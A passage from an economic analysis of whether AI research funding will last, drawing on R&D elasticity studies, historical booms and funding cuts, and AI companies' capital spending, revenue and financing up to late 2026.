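Governments can also improve the return on research by lowering its cost. *Do R&D tax credits work?* (Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen, 2002) compared nine mostly rich countries that changed their tax treatment of research at different times between 1979 and 1997. A 10 per cent fall in the cost of research raised the amount of research by 1 per cent in the short run and by just under 10 per cent in the long run.

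Suppose a company has a $100 million research programme and the government starts paying 10 per cent of the bill. In the short run, the programme grows to $101 million and the company's own spending falls to about $91 million, so the company saves most of the subsidy. In the long run, the programme grows to almost $110 million and the company spends about $99 million, so nearly all of the subsidy funds additional research.

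Companies may take many years to respond fully. If they close the same fraction of the remaining gap each year, these two figures imply that half of the adjustment takes six to seven years. A subsidy that investors expect a later government to repeal would therefore achieve much less than one they expect to last.

Later studies found larger effects. *The Effectiveness of R&D Tax Credits* (Thomson, 2017) used the fact that the same tax change affects research costs differently in industries that rely more on equipment and those that rely more on staff. It found a short-run elasticity of 0.50, more than double earlier cross-country estimates. Guceri and Liu (2017) studied company tax records around a British reform and found an elasticity of about 1.6, high enough that companies add their own money to the subsidy. Some of the response may be ordinary spending that companies relabelled as research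 to claim the credit.

### Scarce researchers

More money does not buy proportionally more research if researchers are scarce. Most American R&D spending goes on pay, and in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) argues that the number of scientists and engineers changes little when pay rises. Using survey data on their wages, Goolsbee found that when the federal government spent more on research, a significant part of the money went into higher pay.

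The effect on pay was strongest in fields connected with defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a magazine-style account, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, got no such rise. This makes defence spending a more likely cause of the increase than a general rise in engineers' pay.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of the effect of research subsidies may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. On that basis, a subsidy that raises research spending by 10 per cent would increase the amount of research by about 7 or 8 per cent, because the rest of the money would go to higher wages for researchers. Companies without a subsidy also have to pay those wages, so some of the subsidised research replaces theirs.

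Specialisation makes the shortage worse. Dugoua and Gerarden found that very few inventors hold patents in both clean and dirty energy, so a company can't quickly turn a gas-turbine engineer into a solar one. Finkelstein argued that clinical trials, by contrast, mainly need money and volunteers, which are easier to find than scientists. This may be one reason why trials responded so strongly.

AI laboratories spend more on computing than on staff, so higher pay would absorb a smaller share of any new funding than it did when federal money raised engineers' pay. But if funding grows faster than chip production, some of it will similarly raise chipmakers' profits.

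### When spending rises and progress slows

Even with enough researchers, each discovery can be harder to make than the last. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp 1999) found that patenting in most of the technologies it studied peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices rose until 1981. If research had remained equally productive, patenting should not have declined before prices did. Popp notes that declining political support is an unlikely explanation, because the drop began under President Carter, when support for energy research was at its highest.

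Popp looked for a cause in patents' citations of earlier patents. Over time, inventors became less likely to cite new energy patents, which suggests those patents gave later inventors less to build on. Ideas ran out fastest when research was most intense, so the decline was uneven. When Popp replaced the citation data with a simple time trend, higher energy prices appeared to reduce research. The extra research was using up good ideas, and the trend could not separate that from the effect of prices.

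Chip research has had the same problem over a longer period. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping chip density doubling every two years required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That is an increase of about 7 per cent a year over four decades. At that rate, a chip industry that doubled its research staff once and then held it constant would improve chips twice as fast at first, but would return to its old pace after about ten years.

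Rising costs per discovery may also explain why the elasticity in the drug study was so low. In the model that Dubois and colleagues use, companies keep entering a market until revenue only just covers costs, so total costs double when revenue does. With an elasticity of 0.23, doubling revenue brings only 17 per cent more drugs, which means the cost of each one rises by about 71 per cent. The easiest drugs to develop may already exist, or companies may be spending more on each drug to make it better than its competitors.

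So research spending could follow revenue closely even if discoveries barely respond. Dubois and colleagues cite another study consistent with this, which found that a 1 per cent increase in market size from Medicare's drug benefit led to 2.8 per cent more early clinical trials. They suggest that companies may start many more trials when the market is larger, but that a smaller share of those trials succeed.

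Growth in AI capital expenditure is therefore a poor measure of progress. It is also impossible to tell from the recent pace of algorithmic improvement alone how much of that improvement would continue if the compute used for experiments stopped growing.

### What a doubling of the market would do

If the elasticity stays constant, research output changes by

(new market ÷ old market)^elasticity

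The table applies this formula to three values. The lowest is the estimate by Dubois and colleagues, and the highest is Acemoglu and Linn's after the conversion to actual use. The middle value is close to what most earlier studies of new drugs found, according to Dubois and colleagues.

| Elasticity | Output if the expected market halves | Output if it doubles | Output if it grows tenfold | Market growth needed to double output |
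|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | −15% | +17% | +70% | 20-fold |
| 0.5 | −29% | +41% | 3.2-fold | 4-fold |
| 1 | −50% | 2-fold | 10-fold | 2-fold |

Suppose investors had expected a future AI market of $1 trillion a year and now expect $2 trillion. Useful discoveries would double with the high elasticity but rise by only 17 per cent with the low one. With the low elasticity, the expected market would have to reach about $20 trillion a year for discoveries to double.

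A low elasticity is more reassuring when expectations fall. If investors halved their forecast of returns, research output would drop by only 15 per cent, because they would abandon the least productive projects first. Anyone who expects enthusiasm about AI's value to greatly accelerate research should also expect disappointment to seriously slow it.

### How far the estimates apply to AI

None of these studies measures AI research, and most cover changes that are small by AI's standards. Populations age slowly, and the hepatitis B recommendation was worth about $518 million a year to vaccine makers. Hyperscalers' capital expenditure, by contrast, is on course to more than triple in two years. An elasticity estimated from changes of a few per cent may be badly wrong for a technology that could multiply the size of the economy.

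Acemoglu and Linn's own model shows how it could fail. In the model, a company develops a drug only if the profit covers both the interest on its cost and the risk that a rival will replace the drug with a better one. The rate at which new drugs appear is therefore

n = aM − r

where M is the size of the market, r is the interest rate, and a combines profitability with the productivity of research. If aM is 15 per cent and r is 5 per cent, a new drug appears on average every ten years. Losing a third of the market halves that rate, and losing two thirds ends research altogether. A rise in the interest rate from 5 to 10 per cent does as much harm as losing a third of the market. A project close to the break-even point can therefore collapse after a modest disappointment, even if research in established industries usually responds gently.

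The way companies pay for research adds to this danger. Finkelstein could assume that vaccine makers had enough money for more trials because the drug industry was rich in capital, but AI laboratories often depend on outside funding. Dubois and colleagues note that when such funding costs more than a company's own cash, current revenue affects research directly. A fall in sales would then lower investors' expectations for a laboratory's next model and also leave the laboratory with less of its own money to build it.

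The drug and vaccine companies were also improving known kinds of product. All six diseases in Finkelstein's study already had a vaccine, so a company that made a better one knew who would buy it. Investing in the next version of AI is a similar bet because AI already has some customers, but investors in transformative AI have no sales of an earlier transformative AI to guide them.

The estimates also cannot separate the hope of profit from the fear of rivals. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, outsiders do all the research because they want to take the leader's market, so the measured response to market size already includes competition. Separating the two would require cases in which a rival made progress while the expected market size stayed the same.

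## Past programmes that lost funding or kept it

We can test the claim that a sufficiently valuable technology always keeps its funding against historical cases in which a funder abandoned a whole field or kept paying after the original reason had gone. Studies of drugs, energy and tax credits can't show what happens in either situation.

### The Lighthill report and the American cuts

In the 1960s AI research depended on a few public funders, mainly ARPA (later DARPA), the US Defense Department's research agency, and Britain's Science Research Council. By the early 1970s, according to the Royal Society (2025), the council was worried that British AI was not delivering what its researchers had promised. It asked the mathematician James Lighthill to report on the field. Lighthill described his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion.

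Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of using computers to study the brain, but not of ambitious attempts to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence. His disapproval threatened Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in Britain. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing Michie's funding. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, also found that the council had steered Lighthill at the start, and traced the criticisms to his lifelong belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. On this evidence, the council had one controversial laboratory and a reviewer likely to dislike the work, but no new information about AI's expected return. In 1982 two more reviewers, one of whom had agreed with Lighthill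 in 1973, recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

American funding also changed for political reasons. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress limited the Defense Department to basic research with a direct military use. Historians disagree about how much AI lost. According to Technology's Stories, ARPA began to cut AI funding in the early 1970s because the field's pioneers had made promises they couldn't keep. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) found that funding for the three leading universities hardly fell, although ARPA demanded more tangible results and moved funds out of robotics. Haigh notes that membership of the main American AI society grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, supposedly the worst years of the first AI winter. Because membership measures interest rather than funding, a few elite laboratories may still have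 suffered badly while the field as a whole grew.

### Expert systems and Lisp machines

The downturn of the late 1980s was much more serious. Companies had been buying expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The computer maker DEC used one called XCON to turn customers' orders into manufacturing instructions, and said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts commercial investment at about $1 billion in 1985 alone. Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed for Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. In 1983, DARPA added the Strategic Computing Program, a ten-year, $1 billion plan that also attracted venture capital.

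Symbolics, the best-known maker of Lisp machines, sold $101.6 million worth of products in 1986 and $55.6 million in 1988. *Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, links part of the fall to the end of the "Star Wars" missile-defence programme, which had led DARPA to fund many expert systems. But the National Research Council records that total federal funding for AI research rose over the same two years, from $252 million to $274 million. A general withdrawal of public money therefore can't explain why the market collapsed.

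Much of the damage came from cheaper general-purpose workstations. Once machines from Sun and other companies could run AI programs well enough, customers stopped paying extra for special hardware. This ruined the makers of Lisp machines but did not make AI any less useful.

Expert systems also cost more and did less than buyers had expected. They were unreliable on cases outside their rules, and specialists had to update the rules as the business changed. Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems by 1989. If each employee cost $150,000 a year, the team cost about $9 million, so the systems probably still saved DEC much more than they cost. Few other companies had an application valuable enough to support such a team. Senator adds that many expert systems automated only a small part of a professional's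 work. Diagnosis, for example, takes up little of a doctor's time. The remaining tasks were bottlenecks in Jones's sense, so they limited the overall gain.

So the return on Lisp machines fell, whereas buyers had misjudged the return on most expert systems from the start. DARPA gave up its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing money towards numerical problems such as weather modelling. Haigh describes a two-decade slump, at least in the English-speaking world; South Korean funding for AI rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Some researchers continued to work on neural networks, the basis of today's models, under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". The companies that abandoned expert systems were mostly right to do so, but very little of their money went to neural networks. Yudkowsky expects investors to make this kind of mistake.

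### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Fear of Japan had motivated much of the American funding. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project to build parallel computers that could reason logically from stored knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum, an American pioneer of expert systems, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Britain and the European Community started their own programmes.

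This fear seems to have been exaggerated, because the public programme that alarmed Congress was small. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts total investment at ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million, with about 100 young engineers. That is $38 million a year over 11 years. The US government was already spending almost three times as much on AI research in 1984, and about seven times as much in 1988. Japanese companies may have spent more of their own money.

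Japan funded the Fifth Generation project to its end in 1992, and it produced working machines, one with 512 processors. According to Tech Monitor, the companies taking part built only one-off prototypes and did not put them into production. The government offered the software free to anyone. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, judged the project more favourably because it had spread information among Japanese companies and changed how other governments organised research. These were real benefits, but they gave no company a reason to pay for a successor project.

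Fear of Japan was enough to start the American programme, but rivalry didn't sustain its funding when results disappointed. DARPA cut back in 1987, five years before the Japanese project ended. Its projects were missing their targets, and Reagan-era budget cuts added to the pressure.

### Railways and optical fibre

Private investors can also fund far too much of a technology that works. Between 1845 and 1847 the British Parliament authorised more than 8,000 miles of new railway, when the existing network was little more than 2,000 miles long. Railway share prices peaked in 1845 and had fallen by more than half by 1850. Many of the new lines competed for the same traffic, and dividends fell far below what promoters had promised.

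Railway building continued for two years after share prices began to fall. Investors had paid only a deposit on their shares and legally owed the rest in instalments, so the companies could keep demanding money from people who regretted investing. Spending on construction peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, around 7 per cent of national income, and then collapsed. The number of people building railways fell from about 250,000 in 1847 to about 36,000 in 1852, and construction did not boom again until the 1860s.

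Companies never built about a third of the authorised lines. Even so, the network in Great Britain grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to 6,000 in 1850, or roughly 600 miles a year during the mania and its immediate aftermath. It then grew by about 300 miles a year, reaching 9,000 miles in 1860. Passenger journeys more than doubled in the 1850s, although the original shareholders did badly.

The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s followed a similar course. American companies invested about $500 billion in networks, much of it borrowed, in the five years after Congress deregulated the industry in 1996. Executives at WorldCom, one of the largest network owners, claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it more than twelvefold in a year. Traffic was actually doubling roughly every year, which was extremely fast, but companies had built for much more.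 By 2002 they were using only a few per cent of the long-distance fibre they had laid.

WorldCom and Global Crossing, another network owner, both went bankrupt in 2002. Annual investment by American carriers fell by about half between 2000 and 2003 and had not returned to its peak ten years later. Internet use kept growing, and the share of American adults with broadband at home rose from about 3 per cent in 2000 to 30 per cent in 2005. New owners had bought the networks cheaply and could make money at prices that would have bankrupted the companies that built them.

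Research suffered more than internet use did. Lucent, the equipment maker that owned Bell Labs, shrank from more than 100,000 employees at the start of 2001 to about 35,000 in 2003, partly by selling divisions. The internet could keep working with less research for a while because the country already had the cables, and better equipment at each end could send more data through them.

AI would benefit less from a similar glut. A buyer of bankrupt data centres would get cheap computing, which could help a laboratory with little money. But fibre lasts for decades, whereas the chips that account for much of an AI data centre's cost become outdated within a few years. Transformative AI may also require much larger systems than any yet built, in which case leftover capacity would be useful only briefly.

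### Three state programmes

Governments can fund projects that will never earn a profit, as long as the political reason for them lasts. In 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a person on the Moon by the end of the decade. He privately told the head of NASA that the point was to beat the Soviet Union. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion, and NASA's budget peaked in 1966 at 4.4 per cent of federal spending. The budget was already falling when astronauts landed in 1969, because contractors had completed most of the development and the Vietnam War was competing for money. NASA cancelled three planned landings in 1970, and by 1975 its share of federal spending was about 1 per cent.

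Space technology still had uses after the Moon landing in 1969, and a presidential task group proposed a space station, a lunar base and an expedition to Mars. President Nixon approved only the space shuttle. The United States had funded the Moon programme to beat the Soviet Union, and once it had won, few politicians would pay for the next stage at close to the same rate. A government that wanted only to build the first transformative AI might also cut funding once the race was over, but it would have no reason to stop until it or a rival succeeded.

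The Superconducting Super Collider shows that a state can stop funding a project before it reaches its goal. The collider, in Texas, was meant to be the world's most powerful particle accelerator. Its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to about $11 billion in 1993, when Congress cancelled it after spending about $2 billion. Finishing it would have cost about $9 billion more, about twice the original estimate for the whole machine. The Cold War had also ended, other countries had contributed much less than planners had hoped, and Congress was trying to reduce the deficit.

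The collider's scientific value had not fallen. In 1994, European countries approved a less powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider, which physicists used to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. The field continued because it had a second group of funders, but its main result came years later than it otherwise would have.

The Manhattan Project continued after its original purpose was gone. The United States began building an atomic bomb because it feared Germany would get one first. By the end of 1944, American investigators in Europe had found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but hardly any of his colleagues followed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb in July.

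Several motives besides momentum helped keep the Manhattan Project going. It had already built most of its factories, so finishing would cost little compared with the total of about $2 billion, and the United States was still at war with Japan. Some officials were also thinking about the Soviet Union. In March 1945 James Byrnes, a senior adviser to President Roosevelt, warned him that the project would face relentless investigation if so much money had produced nothing. Officials who have to answer for money already spent take it into account, even though the investment rule leaves it out. Because all these motives were present at once, the case can't show that any one of them would have been enough.

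### Chip manufacturing

Chip manufacturing kept its funding while becoming steadily more expensive. A leading factory cost $1 billion to $2 billion around 2000 and about $20 billion two decades later. Bloom and colleagues found that research became harder too. About 25 companies could make the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could by the early 2020s.

Progress continued partly because companies that stopped making their own chips still paid others to make them. Many hired TSMC, so one factory could serve demand that had previously supported several. Each generation of chips also earned money from phones, computers and servers before manufacturers had to pay for the next. This is how the industry survived bad years such as 2001, when world chip sales fell by about a third, and went on to introduce new generations throughout the following decade.

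Ordinary sales were not enough to fund some advances in chipmaking. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy 23 per cent of ASML, the Dutch company developing the next machines for printing circuits, and to pay about €1.4 billion towards its research. The three competitors shared the cost because none of them could advance without ASML. The US government also supported chipmakers, approving $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies in 2022 and taking a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel in 2025.

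AI could consolidate as chipmaking did. If most laboratories gave up and their customers moved to the survivors, total research spending might hardly fall. Patent-race models are less optimistic, because in them the leader slows down after its rivals quit. TSMC did not slow down, perhaps because Samsung and Intel were still trying to catch up and customers would pay for better chips.

### Technologies people declined to pursue

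Some technologies attract little money because people object to them. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. AI Impacts had investigated three cases by 2023.

- *Geoengineering*, here meaning reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Scientists and environmental groups opposed even small experiments.
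- *Nuclear power* could have saved some countries billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. Local opposition, accidents and safety rules stopped or slowed construction.
- *Human challenge trials*, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought forward covid vaccines, which AI Impacts values at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. Ethics boards and medical norms discouraged them.

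These figures mostly measure value to the world, so they exaggerate how tempted anyone was. If a drug company had got its covid vaccine approved a month earlier, it would have kept only a small part of the benefit. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt the cases, and says the real temptation could have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. The estimates are also rough. The same essay puts the cost of restricting nuclear power at up to tens of billions of dollars a year, while AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives $1 billion to $10 billion.

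The researchers found their cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing. They didn't count the technologies that people pursued despite serious objections, so the collection can't show how often restraint succeeds. It also lists AI winters, without examining them, among other failures to pursue gain. The history of Lisp machines makes this doubtful, because customers who could buy a cheaper computer had a selfish reason to stop buying them.

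Restrictions on nuclear power meant that companies built fewer plants, learned less from building them and failed to bring costs down, which later made the plants look uneconomic even apart from the restrictions. The same mechanism could matter for AI, but limits on deployment might delay AI laboratories less because they can learn a good deal from experiments without selling anything. AI Impacts also expects developers to capture the value of AI more easily than the value of nuclear power or geoengineering.

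### What a chosen set of cases can show

These cases were all chosen because they are famous or make a useful contrast, so the fraction that lost funding can't be used to estimate AI's chances. They can still disprove universal claims. Neural networks, particle physics and nuclear power all lost support in places where they still had much to offer, so value alone doesn't guarantee funding. Railways and the internet show that a financial crash needn't end progress.

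These examples probably make recovery from lost funding look easier than it is. Railways, the internet and neural networks seem obviously valuable now because someone kept funding them or resumed funding. A method that investors abandoned for good might have been just as valuable, but it would have no later success to draw attention to it.

| Case | Shared with AI in 2026 | Different |
|---|---|---|
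| AI after Lighthill | Bold promises about general intelligence | AI now has many funders and large sales |
| Expert systems and Lisp machines | Specialised hardware and fear of a foreign rival | Current models do a far wider range of work |
| Fifth Generation | National prestige at stake | Companies now sell what they develop |
| Railways | Spending committed years ahead | Track lasts much longer than chips |
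| Telecommunications | Borrowing to build ahead of demand | Fibre was idle, while chips are scarce |
| Apollo | A race with a rival power | Private companies pay, and there is no agreed finish |
| Super Collider | Each step costs more than the last | One legislature could cancel it |
| Manhattan Project | Fear of a dangerous rival | Small relative to the economy, with no need for revenue |
| Chip manufacturing | Few leading firms and paying customers | Progress followed a shared industry plan for decades |
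| Resisted technologies | Public concern about harm to others | Developers can capture more of the value |

Chip manufacturing and telecommunications are the closest comparisons, and they support opposite conclusions about whether AI funding will last. Chip companies largely paid for each new generation with sales of earlier ones. Telecommunications companies borrowed against forecast traffic and went bankrupt even though traffic was still doubling every year. AI companies have paying customers, as chipmakers did, but Anthropic's long computing contracts also depend on a forecast. Its sales could grow very fast and still fall short of what it has promised to pay.

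## AI spending, revenue and financing up to late 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, customers paid far more for AI than a year earlier, but most of the companies building data centres spent more cash than their businesses brought in.

### Capital spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle had combined capital expenditure of $155 billion in 2022, about the same in 2023, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). In June 2026, Wachter and Wachter put the total at $755 billion for 2026, mostly from the companies' own guidance, and $1,090 billion for 2027. They estimated the 2027 figure from contracts, leases and production plans because no company had published one.

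The four largest spenders invested just over $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a blog post compiled from company results. They expected to spend $720–740 billion in the whole of 2026, more than the $690 billion Wachter and Wachter had forecast for the same four. The table combines the two sources, in billions of dollars.

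| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, October guidance | 2027, June estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 (June forecast) | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 785–805 | 1,090 |

The table overstates Microsoft's growth because its 2025 figure is for the financial year that ended in June 2025, while its 2026 guidance is for the calendar year.

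The five companies' spending equalled 1.2 per cent of US GDP in 2025, and the June forecast for 2026 equals 2.4 per cent. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 per cent in the late 1990s. But the five companies' totals cover worldwide spending and include warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. Amazon, for example, spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud division. Subtracting the $155 billion that the five spent in 2022 lowers the 2026 share to 1.9 per cent, and spending outside the United States could account for much of the remaining gap with telecommunications. However, the totals leave out xAI and smaller data-centre owners such as CoreWeave, which spent about $38 billion in 2025.

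Executives justified the spending mainly by pointing to demand. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence on Amazon's or Alphabet's October calls with investors. This is consistent with executives expecting to profit, but they would probably talk to shareholders this way whatever their motives. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, conceded that spreading the investment over 25 years might be more convenient, but said "that's not the world that we live in". A company without rivals could spread the cost much more easily.

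### Revenue and losses at the two largest laboratories

Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter, twelve times its level a year earlier. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that quarterly growth slowed from 144 to 47 per cent. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes this change mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Excluding that charge and share-based pay, profit was 15 per cent of revenue, down from 19 per cent in the second quarter.

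Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The company calculates this figure by scaling up four weeks of usage charges and one month of subscriptions to a full year, so it is neither a forecast nor a year's actual revenue.

OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. Its revenue rose by nearly 50 per cent to $10 billion in the third quarter, as The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* first reported. But its operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.10 for every dollar it earned, down from about $2.60 in 2025, when it spent $34 billion and earned $13 billion, according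 to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

OpenAI's growth then seems to have stalled. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the company's annual sales rate was the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below internal projections. Comparisons with Anthropic are approximate, because Anthropic counts sales made by its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

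Investors were still willing to fund both companies. OpenAI raised $122 billion earlier in 2026. In November it was seeking more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off any stock-market listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic listed its shares that month. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share, but they sold for $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

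Anthropic therefore has plenty of money for the near future. Even before the listing, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, against $70.7 billion in contractual payments due in the year from October 2026. But its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, total $900.9 billion, about half of it due before the end of 2030. After the first year, payments rise to an average of about $117 billion a year through 2030, well above the company's current revenue. Some contracts require Anthropic to pay even if it uses less computing than it ordered.

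In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 55 per cent of its revenue on computing. At that proportion, payments of $117 billion a year would require revenue of about $215 billion, or 2.6 times the October rate. Anthropic has just grown twelvefold in a year and could easily reach that level, but it would be in serious trouble if its sales levelled off as OpenAI's did in the autumn. OpenAI has made similar promises. *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026) reports that it plans to spend about $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030.

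### The revenue needed to repay one year's spending

Suppose the four largest companies invest $730 billion in 2026, the middle of their guidance, and all of it is for AI. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet as putting about 65 per cent of its technical investment into servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest into data centres, which last between 7 and 40 years. The example applies Alphabet's split to all four companies, gives the buildings 20 years and assumes that investors require a return of 10 per cent. The level yearly payment that covers both the cost and the return is

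payment = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

where r is the return and n is the lifetime in years. The servers require $109 billion a year and the buildings $30 billion, so the total is $139 billion a year. If sellers keep half of their revenue after paying for electricity, staff, research and everything else except the hardware and buildings, customers have to pay them $278 billion a year.

A 50 per cent margin of this kind is plausible for a successful laboratory. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's computing costs and adjusted profit together came to about 65 per cent of its revenue, excluding share-based pay. The table shows how the required revenue changes with a shorter chip lifetime or a lower margin.

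| Lifetime of servers | Yearly revenue needed, 50% margin | Yearly revenue needed, 30% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $278 billion | $463 billion |
| 4 years | $359 billion | $599 billion |
| 3 years | $442 billion | $736 billion |

OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of about $131 billion a year in the autumn, less than half of the lowest figure in the table. The cloud companies also earn income from AI by selling their own AI services and using AI to improve their advertising and search. Some of the $730 billion will go toward serving customers who have nothing to do with AI.

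However, each year of construction increases the revenue needed. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. Assuming a six-year lifetime for the investments and a 50 per cent margin, the companies would need about $800 billion of revenue a year to cover what they invest from 2025 to 2027. According to 李's *科技巨头砸这么多钱，AI投资回报率到底行不行?*, the investment bank Morgan Stanley expects businesses to spend about $812 billion on AI in 2027. That would be just about enough, but the bank assumed that AI will spread as cloud computing did, and some of the money would go to other software companies and consultants.

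The six-year lifetime is easiest to defend while chips are scarce, because customers who can't get new chips will rent old ones. In a glut, owners of old chips would have to cut their prices first. The lifetime and the margin would then fall together, moving the requirement from the top left of the table towards the bottom right.

### Where the money comes from

Until recently the largest companies could pay for their data centres with cash from their other businesses. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which is the cash left from their operations after capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Amazon's free cash flow fell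 from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over a year. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion for the quarter, partly due to a European fine and to an inventory of its own AI chips that it was preparing to sell.

Negative free cash flow means that further growth in these companies' spending now depends more on outside financing, as Epoch AI had projected in June. The companies remain very profitable, and this doesn't mean they are close to bankruptcy.

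Bonds are the simplest way to borrow. A large company with a good credit rating can issue them at low interest rates, and can pay the interest from its other businesses if AI revenue disappoints. Oracle has less room to borrow because it is much smaller. In February 2026 it announced a plan to raise $50 billion, partly by selling new shares. Wachter and Wachter describe the plan as sized to fund Oracle's next year of construction.

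Leases let a company use a data centre that somebody else paid for. Microsoft's leases on sites that had not yet opened grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. Alphabet reported $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that had not begun, as well as $924 billion of future purchase commitments. Most of these promises will appear in spending only in later years, so capital expenditure understates how much the companies have already agreed to pay.

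Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets, often pays for the buildings that technology companies lease. Meta is putting in about $8 billion for a 20 per cent stake in two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion. It will rent the sites when they open in 2028 and 2029. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own the other 80 per cent of the Louisiana project, and Blue Owl raised much of the money as debt. Meta can leave after a few years, but it has promised a limited payment if the site is then worth too little. This keeps most of the cost out of Meta's capital expenditure and leaves part of the risk with the lenders.

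Suppliers also fund their customers. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. If a laboratory spends a chipmaker's $10 billion investment on that company's chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales but has in effect swapped chips for shares, with no net gain in cash. This can be sensible because a chip costs much less to make than it sells for. But if the laboratory fails, the chipmaker loses the value of its shares and a large customer at the same time. Lucent lost both loans and customers when telecommunications companies it had lent to failed.

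The same few companies appear throughout the industry's accounts. OpenAI paid Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, about $17.2 billion in 2025, according to 赵's *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍*. That was more than OpenAI's revenue for the year, so investors funded part of it. Wachter and Wachter's estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending rests partly on orders from OpenAI and Anthropic. If either lab had trouble raising money, its suppliers would lose income and have less reason to build.

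### Warnings from regulators and a bank's forecast

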